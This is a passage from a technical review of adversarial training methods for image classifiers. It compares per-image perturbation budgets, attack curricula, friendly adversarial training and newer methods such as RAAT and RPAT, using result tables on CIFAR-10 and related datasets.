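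Fakorede and colleagues justify this by arguing that a vulnerable image already has a high loss and needs little perturbation to raise it further, whereas a robust image needs a larger perturbation for the same increase. The shape of cross-entropy supports the idea. With two classes, lowering the logit margin from 0 to −2 adds 1.43 to the loss, while lowering it from 4 to 2 adds only 0.11. They also state a general theorem that the loss always rises more for the image with the higher initial loss. Without further assumptions, this can't be true of every network, because the vulnerable image might lie on a flat part of the loss surface.

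Their second rule replaces the difference in probabilities with a measure of spread around p_y:

$$s=\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{C}\sum_{k}(p_k-p_y)^2}$$

where C is the number of classes. This measure is never negative, so no budget falls below 8/255. It also treats confident mistakes differently. With ten classes and a = 0.62, a confidently misclassified image gets about 9.7/255, roughly twice what the margin rule would give it. If the model is torn between the correct class and one wrong class, the image gets about 10.6/255. The budget is exactly 8/255 only when the model gives all ten classes the same probability.

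| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | PGD-AT | 84.10% | 52.72% | 47.95% |
| ResNet-18 | Margin rule | 83.78% | 56.25% | 49.96% |
| ResNet-18 | Spread rule | 83.56% | 56.69% | 50.01% |
| WRN-34-10 | PGD-AT | 86.21% | 56.12% | 51.92% |
| WRN-34-10 | Margin rule | 86.82% | 59.18% | 54.16% |
| WRN-34-10 | Spread rule | 86.09% | 59.36% | 54.08% |

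Both rules gained about two points under AutoAttack, and results varied by less than 0.3 points across three runs. The margin rule also gained 3.8 points on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and 1.8 on Tiny ImageNet. These gains are the best evidence for individual budgets, but two other changes could explain part of them. The networks trained at 4/255 for the first 80 of 110 epochs, and most of the budgets after that were above 8/255. Gowal and colleagues had gained a point just by training every image at 9.6/255. A fairer baseline would use the same two stages with one larger budget for all images.

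### Smaller budgets for weak examples, or larger ones?

Most rules for setting budgets give vulnerable images smaller budgets, although there is a plausible case for giving them larger ones. Cheng and colleagues derive a bound on test error in which the smallest margins matter most, and several methods give vulnerable images more weight in the loss.

| Method | Misclassified clean image | Correct image near the boundary | Correct image far from the boundary |
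|---|---|---|---|
| MMA | No attack | Distance to the boundary | Distance to the boundary, up to d_max |
| Instance-adaptive | No attack | Small | Grows while attacks fail |
| CAT | Budget stops growing | Budget stops growing | Grows to 8/255 |
| Margin rule | 4.5/255 to 8/255 | About 8/255 | Up to 14.3/255 |
| Spread rule | 8/255 to 10.6/255 | 8/255 to 10.6/255 | Up to 14.4/255 |

The spread rule is a partial exception, since it raises the budget for images the model confidently misclassifies. The margin rule lowers the budget for these images but performed almost equally well, so the choice seems to have mattered little in that experiment.

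The methods differ more in how far the attack should go. MMA and instance-adaptive training are designed to keep it near the decision boundary, while Fakorede and colleagues let it go well past the boundary to reach a high loss. The second approach does better against AutoAttack, though MMA is the only example of the first in that comparison.

In *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the larger budget should go to images the model classifies with high or low confidence, using one-step training of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They ranked the images in each batch of 128 by the model's confidence in the correct class and split them into four groups. Raising the budget from 8/255 to 16/255 for the most confident group did not destabilize training, but raising it for the least confident group made training prone to the sudden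 collapse typical of one-step methods.

They then used 32 groups of four images. Lowering the budget to 4/255 for only the least confident group raised clean accuracy by 1.06 points, accuracy under PGD-10 by 0.47 and accuracy under C&W by 0.41. Raising it to 12/255 for confident groups made the model slightly more robust but sometimes lowered clean accuracy. These results support smaller budgets for weak images, but the gains in robustness are small, and the collapse may occur only with one-step attacks.

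The method that Zhao and colleagues built on this finding ranks each batch from least to most confident and gives the image at rank r the budget

$$\varepsilon_r = \tfrac{8}{255}+\tfrac{2}{255}\big[\tanh(r-8)-\tanh(120-r)\big]$$

Roughly the eight lowest-confidence images get 4/255, the eight highest-confidence images get 12/255, and the other 112 keep the standard 8/255. (The paper says the ranking runs from highest to lowest confidence, but the formula would then contradict its stated purpose.) The method reached 59.33% accuracy under PGD-50, compared with 55.41% for TDAT, the earlier one-step method whose framework the experiments follow. The method also changes the labels of misclassified images and adds a smoothness penalty, so only part of that gain can be attributed to the budgets.

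## Should the attack grow stronger as training proceeds?

The standard recipe keeps the attack equally strong throughout training. Some methods instead start with a weak attack and strengthen it as training proceeds. OA-AT and the vulnerability-based budgets of Fakorede and colleagues, for example, both begin at 4/255. The idea comes from curriculum learning, in which a model trains on easy examples first and harder ones later. The hypothesis is that a new network learns little from a strong attack, or is even harmed by it.

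### Raising the number of steps

Cai, Du and colleagues (2018), in *Curriculum Adversarial Training*, used the number of PGD steps as their measure of difficulty. They divide training into lessons numbered from 0 to K. In lesson l, the attack takes l steps of size ε/l from the clean image, so lesson 0 is ordinary training and lesson 1 is FGSM. On CIFAR-10, the last lesson has seven steps and the budget is 8/255 throughout. Validation images determine when to move up:

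1. Train for one epoch with the current attack.
2. Measure the share of validation images that the model classifies correctly under every attack from zero steps to l steps.
3. If this share has not risen for ten epochs, restore the weights that scored best and start lesson l + 1.

In every lesson after lesson 0, the attack can move a pixel by up to ε, so later lessons only make the search finer. Fineness is a questionable measure of strength, because a single step in the wrong direction leaves a pixel short of the limit, whereas FGSM always moves it by the full ε.

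Cai and colleagues found that networks became vulnerable again to attacks from earlier lessons. On SVHN, a ResNet-50 reached almost 100% accuracy under six-step and seven-step attacks after lesson 7, but its accuracy under the six-step attack fell below 10% during lesson 9. A robust network should withstand all these attacks, since they differ only in how many steps they take to cover the same distance. The network had probably learned to recognize the perturbations that each attack produces, much as Mądry and colleagues' FGSM-trained network had.

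Their remedy is batch mixing, which puts equal numbers of images attacked with 0, 1, …, l steps into each batch. In lesson 7, a batch of 200 contains 25 images at each of the eight strengths. In *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026) found evidence for keeping old attacks in training. They repeatedly trained a detector against printed-style patterns that hide people from it, then optimized new patterns against the retrained detector. When they trained on three new patterns per round and dropped the old ones, each new detector was worse than its predecessor at resisting the previous round's patterns. Keeping all the old patterns in training prevented this.

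### Why the reported gain did not last

The full method also quantizes the input, reducing every pixel channel to 4 bits, or 16 levels, before the image enters the network. Cai and colleagues counted an image as correct only if the model withstood PGD with 1 to 10, 20, 50 and 100 steps, an attack by Carlini and Wagner, and attacks made without access to the model's weights. On CIFAR-10, the full method reached 69.27%, compared with 46.18% for PGD-AT.

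| Training method | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50, quantized | DenseNet-161 | DenseNet-161, quantized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 45.39% | 46.27% | 46.18% | 47.04% |
| Curriculum | 41.09% | 62.78% | 41.40% | 61.25% |
| Curriculum and batch mixing | 2.85% | 65.93% | 1.20% | 69.27% |

Both networks were less robust when trained with the curriculum alone than with PGD-AT. Adding batch mixing raised accuracy to about 73% under attacks of up to seven steps, but the full set of attacks reduced it to between 1% and 3%. The method appeared to succeed only with quantization, which rounds each channel to one of 16 levels. A budget of 8/255 is about half the distance between adjacent levels, so a perturbation can move a channel by at most one level, and rounding removes many perturbations completely.

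Rounding also gives an attack no useful gradient, because the rounded output stays constant between jumps. An attacker who knows about the rounding can work around this, and Cai and colleagues acknowledge that earlier researchers had easily broken quantization used on its own. None of the test attacks they list was designed for the rounding step, so the 69.27% is weak evidence of robustness.

The gain largely disappeared when Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, trained a wide residual network with a rising number of steps. The curriculum beat PGD-AT by 0.3 points under PGD-20 but trailed it by 4.5 points under the C&W attack. They do not mention quantization. Bai, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness*, still list the original figure, 69.27%, as the curriculum's accuracy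 under PGD-7, without mentioning quantization.

### Measuring how close the attack is to a maximum

Wang and colleagues proposed a different measure of difficulty, the first-order stationary condition (FOSC). It estimates how much more loss the attack could gain if the slope at its current position held across the whole permitted region. Write g for the gradient of the loss at the current perturbation δ. The score is

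$$c(\delta)=\max_{\delta'\in\mathcal{S}}\langle \delta'-\delta,\, g\rangle=\varepsilon\|g\|_1-\langle\delta, g\rangle$$

where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the gradient's absolute values and ⟨δ, g⟩ is the sum of each pixel's displacement times its slope. The second form follows because the best δ′ moves every pixel to the limit in the direction of its gradient, which contributes ε|gᵢ| for each pixel.

Suppose an image has two pixels, the gradient is (3, −1) and ε is 1. For simplicity, the gradient stays the same as the image changes.

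| Displacement, δ | ε‖g‖₁ | ⟨δ, g⟩ | FOSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| (1, 0) | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| (1, −1) | 4 | 4 | 0 |

At (1, 0), the first pixel is already at its best limit. The second could still move by 1 along a slope of size 1, so the score is 1. At (1, −1), neither pixel can raise the loss further, so the score is 0.

Wang and colleagues tested whether a low score means a strong attack by running PGD-10 on an eight-layer, adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. They sorted the attacked test images into 20 groups by score, from 0 to 0.1. Accuracy fell and loss rose roughly linearly as the score approached zero. For individual images, the score fell steadily towards zero during the attack, while the loss levelled off at very different values. A single threshold therefore suits many images when applied to the score but not to the loss.

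However, the FOSC score is also zero wherever the gradient is zero, so it can't distinguish a successful attack from one stopped by masked gradients.

### A falling threshold

Wang and colleagues turn the score into a schedule by stopping the attack on each image once its score is at or below a threshold that falls during training:

$$c_t=\max\!\Big(c_{\max}-\frac{t\,c_{\max}}{T'},\,0\Big)$$

Here t is the epoch, c_max is the starting threshold and T′ is the epoch at which the threshold reaches zero. On CIFAR-10, they set c_max to 0.5 and T′ to 100, and trained for 120 epochs. The threshold is 0.5 at the start, 0.25 at epoch 50 and 0.05 at epoch 90. From epoch 100 on, practically every image gets all ten steps. In the two-pixel example, a threshold of 2 would stop the attack at (1, 0), while a threshold of 0.5 would let it continue to (1, −1). (The published pseudocode has the inequality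 reversed, so it would continue the attack only on images that had already reached the threshold.)

Checking the score takes little extra computation, because the attack needs the same gradient for its next step. The schedule also controls the strength of each attack more precisely than a step count does. Under the step-count curriculum, images attacked with the same number of steps had widely varying scores.

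### Early and late training

The argument for starting with a weak attack came from scores measured over 120 epochs of PGD-AT, where a lower score means that PGD came closer to a maximum of the loss. Scores were much lower at epoch 10 than at epochs 60 and 100, so PGD came close to a maximum more easily early in training. Wang and colleagues took this as a sign that the network was overfitting to strong attacks early on. Low scores alone are poor evidence of overfitting, since a network that has learned little may have a smoother loss surface.

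A more direct test replaced PGD with FGSM for the first 20 epochs. The final network was reportedly significantly more robust, though the improvement appears only in a graph. Late in training, the change raised the share of attacked images with scores between 0 and 0.1 from less than 30% to more than 35%, which means that the weak early attack made the later PGD attack converge better.

A theorem in the same work explains why the attack should be accurate by the end. It limits the average squared gradient of the training objective over T updates to

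$$4\sigma\sqrt{\frac{L\Delta}{T}}+\frac{2L_{\theta x}^2\,\delta}{\mu}$$

In this formula, δ is the largest FOSC score the attack may leave, σ measures the noise from using small batches, and Δ is the gap between the initial loss and its minimum. L and L_θx limit how quickly the gradients change, and μ measures how sharply the loss curves down around its peak. The first term shrinks with longer training, but the second remains as long as the attack is inaccurate.

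The theorem doesn't support starting with a weak attack, though, because it uses the same δ for every update, and a smaller δ is always better. It also assumes that the loss has a single peak within each image's permitted region, whereas Mądry and colleagues found many separate peaks in their 100,000-start experiment.

The table compares the two curricula with PGD-AT on CIFAR-10. The PGD-AT figures for the wide network match those Mądry and colleagues had published.

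| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 layers | PGD-AT | 66.31% | 40.02% | 36.33% |
| 8 layers | Rising step count | 72.40% | 40.12% | 35.77% |
| 8 layers | Falling FOSC threshold | 72.17% | 42.40% | 37.26% |
| Wide residual | PGD-AT | 87.3% | 45.8% | 46.8% |
| Wide residual | Rising step count | 77.43% | 46.06% | 42.28% |
| Wide residual | Falling FOSC threshold | 85.03% | 48.70% | 47.27% |

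The FOSC schedule gained 2.4 and 2.9 points under PGD-20, but only 0.9 and 0.5 under C&W. Most of the gain therefore depended on testing with the same loss used in training. These experiments predate AutoAttack, so the remaining advantage is uncertain. Both curricula raised clean accuracy by about six points on the small network, which may be their clearest benefit, but both had lower clean accuracy than PGD-AT on the wide network.

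*Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (2020) points out that both schedules also need tuning by hand. Its method, friendly adversarial training, acts as an implicit curriculum because the attack needs more steps to fool the network as training proceeds.

### A controlled test of budget warm-up

The simplest schedule raises the budget from zero to its final value over the first few epochs. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) tested this warm-up in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, keeping everything else fixed. Only two of the 21 published training setups they list, those of Cai and colleagues and Qin and colleagues, strengthened the attack during an initial phase. Qin and colleagues raised the budget from zero to 8/255 over 15 epochs.

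Pang and colleagues increased the attack budget linearly over the first 10, 15 or 20 epochs, to a final value of 8/255. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 110 epochs using PGD-AT with steps of 2/255, batches of 128 and a weight decay of 0.0005. The learning rate started at 0.1 and fell tenfold at epoch 100 and again at epoch 105. From each run, they kept the weights with the highest accuracy under PGD-10.

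| Length of warm-up | Clean accuracy | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.52% | 53.58% | 48.51% |
| 10 epochs | 82.64% | 53.65% | 48.44% |
| 15 epochs | 82.75% | 53.27% | 48.17% |
| 20 epochs | 82.78% | 53.62% | 48.48% |

The warm-up made almost no difference. All three AutoAttack results were below the baseline without warm-up, but by at most 0.34 points, and the longest warm-up came within 0.03 points of the baseline. For comparison, robust accuracy in Gowal and colleagues' experiments varied by ±0.23 points between runs of the same setup, though on a larger network.

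This is strong evidence against a lasting benefit from a short, gentle start in the standard CIFAR-10 setting. It is weaker evidence about long schedules, because the warm-up took up at most 18% of training and at least 90 epochs at full strength followed it. The FOSC threshold, by contrast, took 100 of 120 epochs to reach zero.

Pang and colleagues kept the best weights from each run, which could also have hidden a benefit of the curriculum. In Cai and colleagues' experiments, PGD-AT's test accuracy peaked at around 45% and then fell while its training accuracy kept rising. If a curriculum mainly delays this overfitting, keeping the best weights already provides much of the same benefit. That might partly explain why a weak start helped in one experiment and not in the other, but the two also used different networks, learning rates and weight decay.

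### When a gradual start may still help

Strengthening the attack during training is most plausibly useful when the perturbation budget is large. Sitawarin, Chakraborty and Wagner (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Through Progressive Hardening*, warn that adversarial training with a large perturbation can produce a model that always predicts the same class. They propose moving from easy to hard examples as a remedy.

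The loss function helps explain this failure. A network that ignores its input and gives ten classes equal probability has a cross-entropy of about 2.3 on every image, and no perturbation can raise it. If a strong attack pushes a new network's loss well above 2.3, the network can easily reduce it by ignoring the input. Starting with a smaller budget gives the network time to learn something useful. This failure may have occurred in Ding and colleagues' experiments, where PGD-AT at 24/255 had an accuracy of about 10% on both clean and attacked images.

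Cai and colleagues probably ran into the same problem on SVHN with a budget of 12/255. Their PGD-AT baseline with a ResNet-50 scored 19.59% under attacks of up to ten steps, under the full set of attacks, and with or without quantization. The digit 1 makes up 5,099 of the 26,032 SVHN test images, which is also 19.59%, so the network had almost certainly learned to predict "1" for every image.

The curriculum alone did not make this network robust either. Without quantization or batch mixing, its accuracy under the full set of attacks was 0.00%. With batch mixing from the start and no curriculum, accuracy was 32.65%. In this case, including weaker attacks in training helped more than ordering the attacks by strength.

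Starting with a weak attack also seems to help less when the task is easy. Wang and colleagues found that the gains from both curricula tended to shrink as they lowered the training budget from 8/255 to 2/255.

An experiment with graph neural networks, which classify items using the links between them, gives another reason to start with a weak attack. In *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* (Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani, 2026), the training loss combines ordinary cross-entropy with a penalty for outputs that change under attack. The attack budget rises from zero to its full value over the first 50 epochs. An untrained network's outputs carry no useful information, so a full-strength penalty at the start would hold the network close to meaningless predictions.

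Mafi and colleagues call the gradual increase essential. They report that without it, training became erratic and both clean and robust accuracy fell. They give no figures for that comparison, and their attack uses a formula based on the network's weights and the graph instead of PGD. A penalty like theirs, which compares attacked predictions with clean ones, doesn't always need a warm-up. TRADES has such a penalty, so their explanation should also apply to it, yet it trains well on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 without a warm-up.

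Starting with a weak attack can save computation even where it leaves robustness unchanged. Cai and colleagues report that their basic curriculum shortened training considerably. Hou and colleagues' Spiking-PGD also saves computation by being rough early in training and exact by the end.

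## Should the attack stop as soon as the model is fooled?

Standard PGD keeps raising the loss after the model has misclassified the image. Friendly adversarial training (FAT) stops the attack at the first mistake or a few steps later. *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, which introduced FAT, gives two reasons for stopping early. Real attackers only need to fool the model, so training should use the same kind of perturbation, and full-strength attacks can make the training task too hard.

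The first reason is weak, because a robust model has to be right everywhere in the permitted region, including beyond the point where the attack first fools it. The case for FAT therefore depends mostly on the second reason.

The idea is older than FAT. Pang and colleagues trace it to the runner-up in the defence track of a 2018 competition, and Sitawarin and colleagues independently proposed a similar method in 2020.

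### The mistake with the lowest loss

PGD-AT looks for the perturbation with the highest loss. FAT looks for the lowest loss among the perturbations that fool the model:

$$\hat\delta=\arg\min_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad L(\theta,x+\delta,y)-\min_{j}L(\theta,x+\delta,j)\ge\rho$$

Here j runs over all the classes, and ρ is a small positive number. To meet the condition, the model must score some wrong class higher than the correct one by at least ρ. With cross-entropy, the left side of the condition equals the highest logit minus the correct class's logit. If ρ is 0.7, for example, the wrong class must be at least about twice as probable as the correct one. When no perturbation within the budget can fool the model, FAT uses the perturbation with the highest loss, as PGD-AT does.

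In practice, FAT approximates this with a small change to PGD, called PGD-K-τ. The attack takes at most K steps, and τ is the number of extra steps it may take once the model is wrong. Before each step, the algorithm checks the model's label:

1. If the label is wrong and no extra steps remain, stop.
2. If the label is wrong and extra steps remain, use one up.
3. Take an ordinary PGD step and project the result back into the budget.

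Suppose the attack starts from the clean image with steps of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255, and the model first makes a mistake after step 3.

| After step | Largest possible perturbation | Model's label | With τ = 0 | With τ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2/255 | Correct | Continues | Continues |
| 2 | 4/255 | Correct | Continues | Continues |
| 3 | 6/255 | Wrong | Stops | Uses first extra step |
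| 4 | 8/255 | Wrong | | Uses second extra step |
| 5 | 8/255 | Wrong | | Stops |

PGD-10 would take five more steps. With τ = 0, no pixel channel has moved by more than 6/255, and any channel whose gradient changed sign during the attack has moved less. An image that fools the model after one step moves by at most 2/255 per channel, and an image that the model already misclassifies gets no perturbation. Early stopping therefore acts like a smaller budget for images that are easy to attack, without computing or storing a budget for each image. MMA also trains near the decision boundary, but it has to search for the boundary by bisection.

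From the fourth step on, the perturbation can reach the full 8/255, so early stopping no longer limits its size. Stopping early still probably leaves the loss lower than PGD-10 would.

FAT treats τ times α as an approximation to ρ. The approximation is loose because τα is a distance in pixel values and ρ is a difference in loss, and the relationship between them depends on how steep the loss is around each image.

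### Do full-strength attacks mix the classes?

The argument that full-strength attacks are too hard is based on what the FAT researchers call cross-over mixture. If birds and deer form two clusters of points on either side of a decision boundary, ten attack steps may carry points from each cluster deep into the other. The network then has to separate attacked birds from the clean deer around them. If the attack stops early, its points lie just across the boundary, and a small shift of the boundary can classify them correctly.

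To look for this in a real network, the researchers trained an eight-layer network on clean photographs of birds and deer, then plotted its seventh-layer outputs for clean and attacked images in two dimensions. The clean images formed separate groups. Images attacked with PGD-20 were heavily mixed, while images from a 20-step attack that stopped at the first mistake were not. A wide residual network trained on all ten classes gave similar plots.

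These plots are weak evidence that mixing harms training. A successful attack makes the network respond to a bird much as it responds to a deer, and a network first trained on clean images has had little chance to learn to resist this. The images themselves need not overlap. Wang and colleagues' 2026 work on robust alignment cites an earlier finding that the classes in common datasets usually lie more than 2ε apart. If so, the mixing comes from the network's current state, and adversarial training should gradually remove it, though it could slow learning until then.

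### What the robustness bound assumes

FAT also comes with a theorem. Let R be the share of inputs that some permitted perturbation makes the model misclassify. The theorem states that

$$R \le \mathbb{E}\,[L(\theta,x,y)]+\mathbb{E}\,[L^{*}(\theta,x,y)]$$

If the attack can fool the model on an image, L* is the lowest loss among the misclassified perturbations, plus ρ. Otherwise, L* is the highest loss within the budget.

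R counts each error once, however confident the mistake is. A loss that is at least 1 on every error therefore gives an upper bound on the number of errors, and the smallest such loss gives the tightest bound. If two perturbations fool the model on the same image with losses of 1.2 and 5, both losses are valid upper bounds on the count of 1, but 1.2 is much closer.

The theorem assumes that the loss is never negative and is at least 1 on every misclassified input. Ordinary cross-entropy can be as low as 0.69 on a misclassified input, but dividing it by ln 2 raises that minimum to 1.

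A more important assumption is that the attack finds a misclassified perturbation whenever one exists. If PGD misses it, the image contributes only the highest loss PGD reached while the model still classified the image correctly. This loss can be well below 1, so the average training loss may fall below the true error rate. The guarantee therefore does not protect against gradient masking.

Even with a perfect attack, a tighter bound isn't necessarily a better training target. The inequality holds for any fixed classifier, but it doesn't show that minimizing L* leads to a more robust network than minimizing the highest loss. (The clean-loss term is also unnecessary. The last step of the proof shows that the L* term alone is at least R, which suits FAT, since its weight updates use only the attack's output.)

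### Accuracy and computation

The FAT researchers trained an eight-layer network and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with every value of τ from 0 to 10, repeating each setting five times. The attack took up to ten steps of 0.007 (1.8/255), with the total perturbation limited to 8/255. As τ increased, clean accuracy fell, while accuracy under FGSM, PGD and C&W attacks rose at first and then levelled off above a τ of about 2. The researchers therefore recommend values from 0 to 3.

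The plateau is consistent with early stopping working as a smaller budget. With τ = 3, even an image that fools the model on the first step gets four steps, which can move a pixel by 7.1/255. Larger values of τ can hardly increase the perturbation's size.

Stopping early also saves computation. FAT's average number of attack steps per image was well below ten, especially at the start of training, and jumped slightly when the learning rate fell. The full saving requires removing finished images from the batch, because otherwise the attack keeps running on the whole batch until the most robust image is finished.

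FAT also worked with larger training budgets. With a ResNet-18, standard adversarial training basically failed above a budget of about 0.06 (15/255), while FAT with τ = 0 or 1 still worked at much larger ones. Each step was a tenth of the budget, so an image that fooled the model at step 2 was perturbed by at most a fifth of the budget, or 7.7/255 at the largest budget of 0.15. Images that fooled the model this early were therefore perturbed by about the usual amount or less.

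Stronger tests by Addepalli and colleagues partly confirm this tolerance. After training at 16/255, FAT was more accurate than PGD-AT on clean images and against attacks at 8/255, but not against attacks at 16/255.

The next table shows FAT's main results on wide residual networks, with τ rising from zero during training. Test settings differ slightly between the three groups, so comparisons are valid only within a group.

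| Method | Training budget | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 8/255 | 87.30% | 45.80% | 46.80% |
| FAT | 8/255 | 89.34% | 46.13% | 46.82% |
| FAT | 16/255 | 87.00% | 49.86% | 48.65% |
| TRADES | 8/255 | 84.92% | 57.18% | 54.72% |
| FAT for TRADES | 8/255 | 86.38% | 56.65% | 54.51% |
| FAT for TRADES | 16/255 | 84.39% | 57.67% | 54.62% |
| MART | 8/255 | 83.62% | 58.24% | 53.67% |
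| FAT for MART | 8/255 | 86.40% | 57.89% | 52.28% |
| FAT for MART | 16/255 | 84.39% | 59.13% | 52.85% |

At 8/255, FAT raised clean accuracy by 1.5 to 2.8 points, with little change in robust accuracy under PGD-20. Its larger gain in robustness, at 16/255, depends on comparison with an old PGD-AT baseline from Mądry and colleagues. In 2026, Wang and colleagues used PGD-AT to train a slightly smaller network to 87.49% clean accuracy and 54.37% robust accuracy under PGD-100. FAT at 16/255 had about the same clean accuracy but only 49.56% robust accuracy under PGD-100. Some of that gap comes from checkpoint selection, since the FAT figures are from the last epoch and the 2026 figures are from the best one.

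In the MART rows, at 16/255, FAT gained 0.9 points under PGD-20 but lost 0.8 under C&W. When the researchers increased the training budget for PGD-AT and FAT, accuracy likewise rose under PGD and fell under C&W. They attribute this to the two attacks following different gradients, so that training on one gives limited protection against the other.

### The retest under AutoAttack

Pang and colleagues tested FAT on a ResNet-18 in the same controlled setup as their budget warm-up experiment. They raised τ by one at each of two epochs and tried three schedules.

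| Epochs at which τ rises | Clean accuracy | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No early stopping (PGD-AT) | 82.52% | 53.58% | 48.51% |
| 40 and 70 | 86.52% | 52.65% | 46.60% |
| 40 and 100 | 86.56% | 53.22% | 46.04% |
| 60 and 100 | 85.67% | 52.90% | 45.96% |

FAT raised clean accuracy by three to four points. It reduced robustness by less than one point under PGD-10 but by 1.9 to 2.6 points under AutoAttack, several times the variation that Gowal and colleagues found between runs. The claim that FAT improves clean accuracy without reducing robustness therefore does not hold in this experiment.

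### Is FAT better than a smaller budget?

Using a smaller training budget for every image also raises clean accuracy and lowers robustness. FAT is worth using only if it loses less robustness for the same gain in clean accuracy. Pang and colleagues did not train a PGD-AT model with a smaller budget, so their experiment can't show whether it does, but other results allow a rough comparison. The table gives the robust accuracy lost for each point of clean accuracy gained.

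| Change | Clean accuracy gained | Robust accuracy lost | Loss per point gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT to FAT, Pang and colleagues | 3.15 to 4.04 | 1.91 to 2.55 | 0.48 to 0.81 |
| PGD-AT to FAT, Addepalli and colleagues | 3.24 | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| Budget from 8/255 to 4/255, Hou and Liu | 4.44 | 4.51 | 1.02 |
| Budget from 9.6/255 to 8/255, Gowal and colleagues, extra images | 1.54 | 0.36 | 0.23 |

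FAT did better than halving the budget in Hou and Liu's comparison, but their networks were unusually weak. The small budget cut in Gowal and colleagues' experiment lowered robustness less than FAT did in Pang and colleagues' retest, though Gowal and colleagues started from a budget above 8/255 and used 500,000 extra images. FAT lowered robustness far less in Addepalli and colleagues' experiments than in the retest, which suggests that its value depends heavily on the training setup.

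The FAT and PGD-AT models closest in clean accuracy come from two separate papers. Addepalli and colleagues' FAT-trained ResNet-18 beat Fakorede and colleagues' PGD-AT ResNet-18 by only 0.26 points in clean accuracy and 0.19 points under AutoAttack. On these figures, FAT has no real advantage. A proper test would train models with both methods in the same setup and vary the PGD-AT budget until their clean accuracies matched.

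### Milder attacks only near the boundary

FAT could still beat a uniformly smaller budget if weakening the attack on some images does no harm. Wang and colleagues looked for such images in 2026. They defined a boundary image as one that the model classifies correctly but misclassifies after an attack of only 0.8/255, a tenth of the usual budget. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs. In each run, they reduced the perturbation to either 0.8/255 or zero for only one group, either the boundary images or the other correctly classified images.

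Weakening the attack on boundary images had almost no effect on robustness, and a small perturbation gave better clean accuracy than a full one. Weakening it on the other images made the network much less robust.

This may explain why FAT loses robustness under AutoAttack. An image that fools the model at the third step of 2/255 can be nearly 6/255 from the nearest mistake, far outside the boundary group, yet FAT still weakens the attack on it. Another possible explanation for the result is that the boundary group is so small that its treatment hardly matters.

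The method built on this finding, Robust Alignment Adversarial Training (RAAT), changes the training examples in two ways:

- **Perturbation size.** Boundary images get 0.8/255, and images that withstand this small attack get the full 8/255. As the loss is written, images that the model already misclassifies also get 0.8/255.
- **Mixed images.** RAAT makes two randomly cropped and flipped versions of each image, attacks both and blends them. A penalty pushes the prediction for the blend towards the same blend of the two clean predictions. It applies only to images that the model classifies correctly.

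Attacking two versions of each image roughly doubles the cost of the inner attack, and finding the boundary images adds to it.

### Full-strength attacks with a smoother response

In 2025, Wang and Liu instead kept every perturbation at full strength. They measured how much a PGD-AT network's logits changed between each clean test image and its attacked version. On average, the logits changed less when the attack succeeded than when it failed. They conclude that the network has learned to ignore perturbations too well on the hard images, where attacks succeed, and that these images are too close to the decision boundary.

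A simpler explanation for the measurement is that an image near the decision boundary needs only a small change in its logits to get a new label, so successful attacks can produce small logit changes even if the network has learned nothing special about those images.

Their method, Robust Perception Adversarial Training (RPAT), adds a penalty at the midpoint between the clean and attacked images. Write z(x) for the logits of the clean image, z(x′) for those of the attacked image and z(m) for those of the midpoint. The penalty is the mean squared difference between

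$$2\,[z(m)-z(x)]\quad\text{and}\quad 2\,[z(x')-z(m)]$$

Suppose the correct class's logit falls from 6 to 5 over the first half of the perturbation and from 5 to 1 over the second. The penalty pushes the model towards an even decline, such as 6 to 3.5 to 1. It resembles Qin and colleagues' penalty on curvature, but it applies to the logits and only along the direction of the attack.

The table compares both methods on CIFAR-10. It includes Consistency-AT, an earlier method that penalizes differences between the predictions for two attacked versions of an image, because RAAT extends that idea. The last three rows add the new methods to ReBAT, a stronger baseline that averages the network's weights during training.

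| Network | Method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | PGD-AT | 82.92% | 46.74% |
| ResNet-18 | RPAT | 83.20% | 48.00% |
| ResNet-18 | Consistency-AT | 83.42% | 47.72% |
| ResNet-18 | RAAT | 83.69% | 47.94% |
| WRN-28-10 | PGD-AT | 87.49% | 50.96% |
| WRN-28-10 | Consistency-AT | 86.90% | 50.83% |
| WRN-28-10 | RAAT | 87.54% | 51.76% |
| PreActResNet-18 | ReBAT | 82.09% | 50.72% |
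| PreActResNet-18 | ReBAT with RPAT | 82.63% | 51.00% |
| PreActResNet-18 | ReBAT with RAAT | 82.76% | 51.65% |

The WRN-28-10 rows compare RAAT with PGD-AT at equal clean accuracy, a comparison missing for FAT. RAAT was 0.80 points more robust, about three times the spread between runs. The gain can't all be credited to the milder perturbations, because RAAT also adds the penalty on mixed images. Wang and colleagues report that each part helped when they tested it alone on a ResNet-18. But on that network, full RAAT was only 0.22 points more robust under AutoAttack than Consistency-AT, which attacks every image at full strength. That difference is smaller than the spread between runs.

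RPAT's benefit varied with the method it was added to. It raised AutoAttack accuracy by 1.26 points for both PGD-AT and Consistency-AT, but lowered it by 0.15 points for TRADES. For MART, it raised AutoAttack accuracy by 0.33 points but lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 points. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, adding RPAT to PGD-AT raised clean accuracy by 1.7 points and left AutoAttack accuracy almost unchanged.

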